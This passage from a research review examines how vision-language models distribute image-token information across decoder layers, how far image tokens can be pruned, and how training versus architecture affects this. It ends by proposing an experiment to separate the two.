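In Molmo, image information was most concentrated around the middle layers and more evenly spread in the early and late layers. The image token vectors used more directions as depth increased, until the number dropped suddenly near the last layer. Vectors from pictures with more objects also used more directions, so crowded scenes leave less redundancy to remove.

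The deletion tests are consistent with this. With 99% of the image tokens deleted, the models could still detect whether two given colours were both present, although guessing inflates scores on such yes/no questions. Accuracy at counting the shapes halved when 50% of the tokens were deleted and was close to zero at 75%.

After Molmo's first layer, probes could already predict the number of objects well from the text tokens, which suggests that some image information reaches those tokens almost immediately. Other properties, such as the dominant type of object in a photograph, became readable only gradually. But a successful probe shows only that a token stores information. Counting collapsed after the image tokens were deleted, which suggests that the information already in the text tokens was not enough to produce an exact answer.

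To study the effect of training, Hannan and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of Molmo-7B-O with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each version was trained on about 66,000 to 69,000 examples, based on either COCO or GQA images, for one of three tasks: describing an object's position in words, drawing a box around a described object, or drawing the box when the prompt also gave a second object's coordinates.

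| Training task | Effect in early layers | Effect in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Describing positions | More concentrated, higher stable rank | Less concentrated |
| Drawing boxes | Less concentrated, lower rank | More concentrated, lower rank |

The training task therefore affects where in the decoder the image information concentrates. In all cases, the text vectors changed much more than the image vectors, possibly in part because the learning rate for the vision part was 25 times lower than the base rate.

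Hannan and colleagues conclude that a sufficient ratio of complex visual data is crucial for changing how models distribute image information. Their six versions differ in task and image source, but they ran no series that varied this ratio. They also didn't repeat the deletion test after fine-tuning, so their experiment can't show whether a more concentrated representation makes pruning riskier, because a few tokens matter more, or easier, because the others matter less.

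### Training a model to lose its image tokens

The fine-tuning experiment by Ghosh and colleagues directly connects training to withdrawal. They used LoRA to train shortened versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the full models' outputs, repeating this for cuts at different depths. Captions recovered better than answers about charts.

Before fine-tuning, the shortened models performed poorly unless they kept their image tokens until deep layers. After fine-tuning, they performed usefully even when the tokens were removed considerably earlier. Caption quality recovered almost to the full model's level when the tokens were removed late, but not when they were removed early. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that chart answers recovered less partly because exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct number.

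The architecture alone does not determine the information horizon, because additional training can teach either model to take in more of what it needs from the image before its image tokens are removed. Models trained from the start with unusual image processing, such as ViCA, also suggest that training affects the horizon.

The result from Ghosh and colleagues supports the training explanation only in part. They trained the models specifically to work without late image tokens, which moved the horizon earlier. This doesn't show that ordinary training on more or harder images moves it later. Some of the recovery in captioning may also come from learning the full model's style and typical phrases. Fine-tuning another copy without images would show how much of the recovery comes from this.

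### Comparisons across models

Two further studies compare models with different training histories, though neither isolates training. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) examined what image tokens encode in Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They gave each model 740 COCO photographs without text and applied independent component analysis, a method for finding directions along which the token vectors vary independently. For each direction, they took the 100 image tokens with the highest values. They classed the direction as object-selective if most of these tokens showed the same kind of object, and as position-selective if they came from nearly the same place in the picture.

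Object-selective directions were common in the early layers of all three models and rarer in the middle layers. They became more common again in the deep layers of LLaVA and Gemma. In Qwen's deep layers they stayed rare, while position-selective directions increased markedly. Qwen's pattern would be consistent with a decoder that keeps organizing image information by location in its later layers, which localization might require.

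Gemma's pattern is closer to LLaVA's than to Qwen's, even though the developers of both Gemma and Qwen trained the language model on large amounts of image data. This suggests that such training isn't the main cause of the differences. Kitano and colleagues stress that the models differ in training data, position encoding, attention and how they divide images into tokens. Their method also shows only what the vectors contain, and a direction that encodes position may have no effect on the answer.

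The other comparison involves diffusion-based models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps. Every answer token can attend to every other. *A Comprehensive Study on Visual Token Redundancy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaDA-V, whose language model was trained for diffusion from scratch, and LaViDa-Dream, whose language model was converted from an ordinary one that generates one token at a time.

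On tasks with short answers, pruning at the first step lowered both models' performance. With DivPrune and 25% of the image tokens left, LLaDA-V kept 79% of its performance and LaViDa-Dream kept 77%. The models differed on longer answers when pruning began halfway through the steps.

| Model | InfoVQA, all tokens | InfoVQA, 25% left | DocVQA, all tokens | DocVQA, 25% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | 66.2 | 65.0 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
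| LaViDa-Dream | 35.5 | 15.9 | 55.1 | 23.9 |

Li and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly the answer tokens attend to one another. In LLaDA-V this attention is strong, which they think lets the model recover lost image information during the remaining steps. A simpler possibility is that LLaDA-V had largely settled its answers by the halfway point. LaViDa-Dream's losses are harder to interpret, because its scores were almost as low even when pruning began three-quarters of the way through. The study can't separate the effect of diffusion training from the models' other differences, because it includes only one model of each kind.

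### Is capability the cause?

Wu and colleagues attribute the later horizon in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to its greater "visual capability", which they judge by scores on the same benchmarks they use to find the horizon. Better data, higher resolution or a stronger decoder could each raise those scores, and each could also move the horizon by itself. "Capability" therefore describes the combined result of these differences, and comparing two models isn't enough to show which difference matters.

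The third model that Wu and colleagues tested, InternVL3.5-8B, doesn't fit a simple ranking by capability either. It is newer than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its horizon for general questions comes earlier relative to its depth.

A better test of capability would compare models of different sizes from one family, since these share most of their design and training data. Huang and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL models of different sizes and found that larger models needed about the same share of their image tokens as smaller ones, which is some evidence against a strong effect of capability. But they measured how many tokens the models need, not how deep in the decoder the models need them.

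### The missing experiment

To separate the effects of training from those of design, a study would need to train one architecture on several training mixtures and run the same image-token withdrawal test on each resulting model. None of the studies discussed here does this. LLaVA-1.5 would be a practical choice because it trains quickly. Training it on five mixtures, with three random seeds each, would take about 16 days on one machine with eight processors.

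The mixtures could contain equal numbers of examples but different shares of photographs, documents, charts and localization tasks. A separate series could vary the number of examples while keeping these shares fixed. For each model, researchers would delete all image tokens after each layer in turn and plot the share of the image's benefit that remains, with a blind test as the baseline. They should use only questions that every model answers correctly with the image. Otherwise, a model trained on documents might seem to have a later horizon only because it can read text that the others can't read at any layer.

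Repeating the experiment with dynamic resolution would show whether design and training interact. If training is the main cause, adding documents to the training mixture should move the horizon later at both resolutions. If resolution is the main cause, the horizon should move when the resolution changes, regardless of the mixture. If adding documents moves the horizon only at high resolution, neither explanation is enough on its own.

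Researchers could run a cheaper first test with some existing models. They could compare LLaVA-1.5-7B with ShareGPT4V-7B, which has largely the same design but was trained on 1.2 million image-caption pairs in the first stage instead of 558,000. They could also compare it with Lee and Hwang's version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. For a more recent design, they could compare Qwen3-VL-8B with Cosmos Nano, NVIDIA's further-trained version. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, NVIDIA further trained the vision encoder, the connectors and the language model.

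A different horizon within any of these pairs would be strong evidence that training matters. The same horizon would be less conclusive, because training differs much less within these pairs than between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL.
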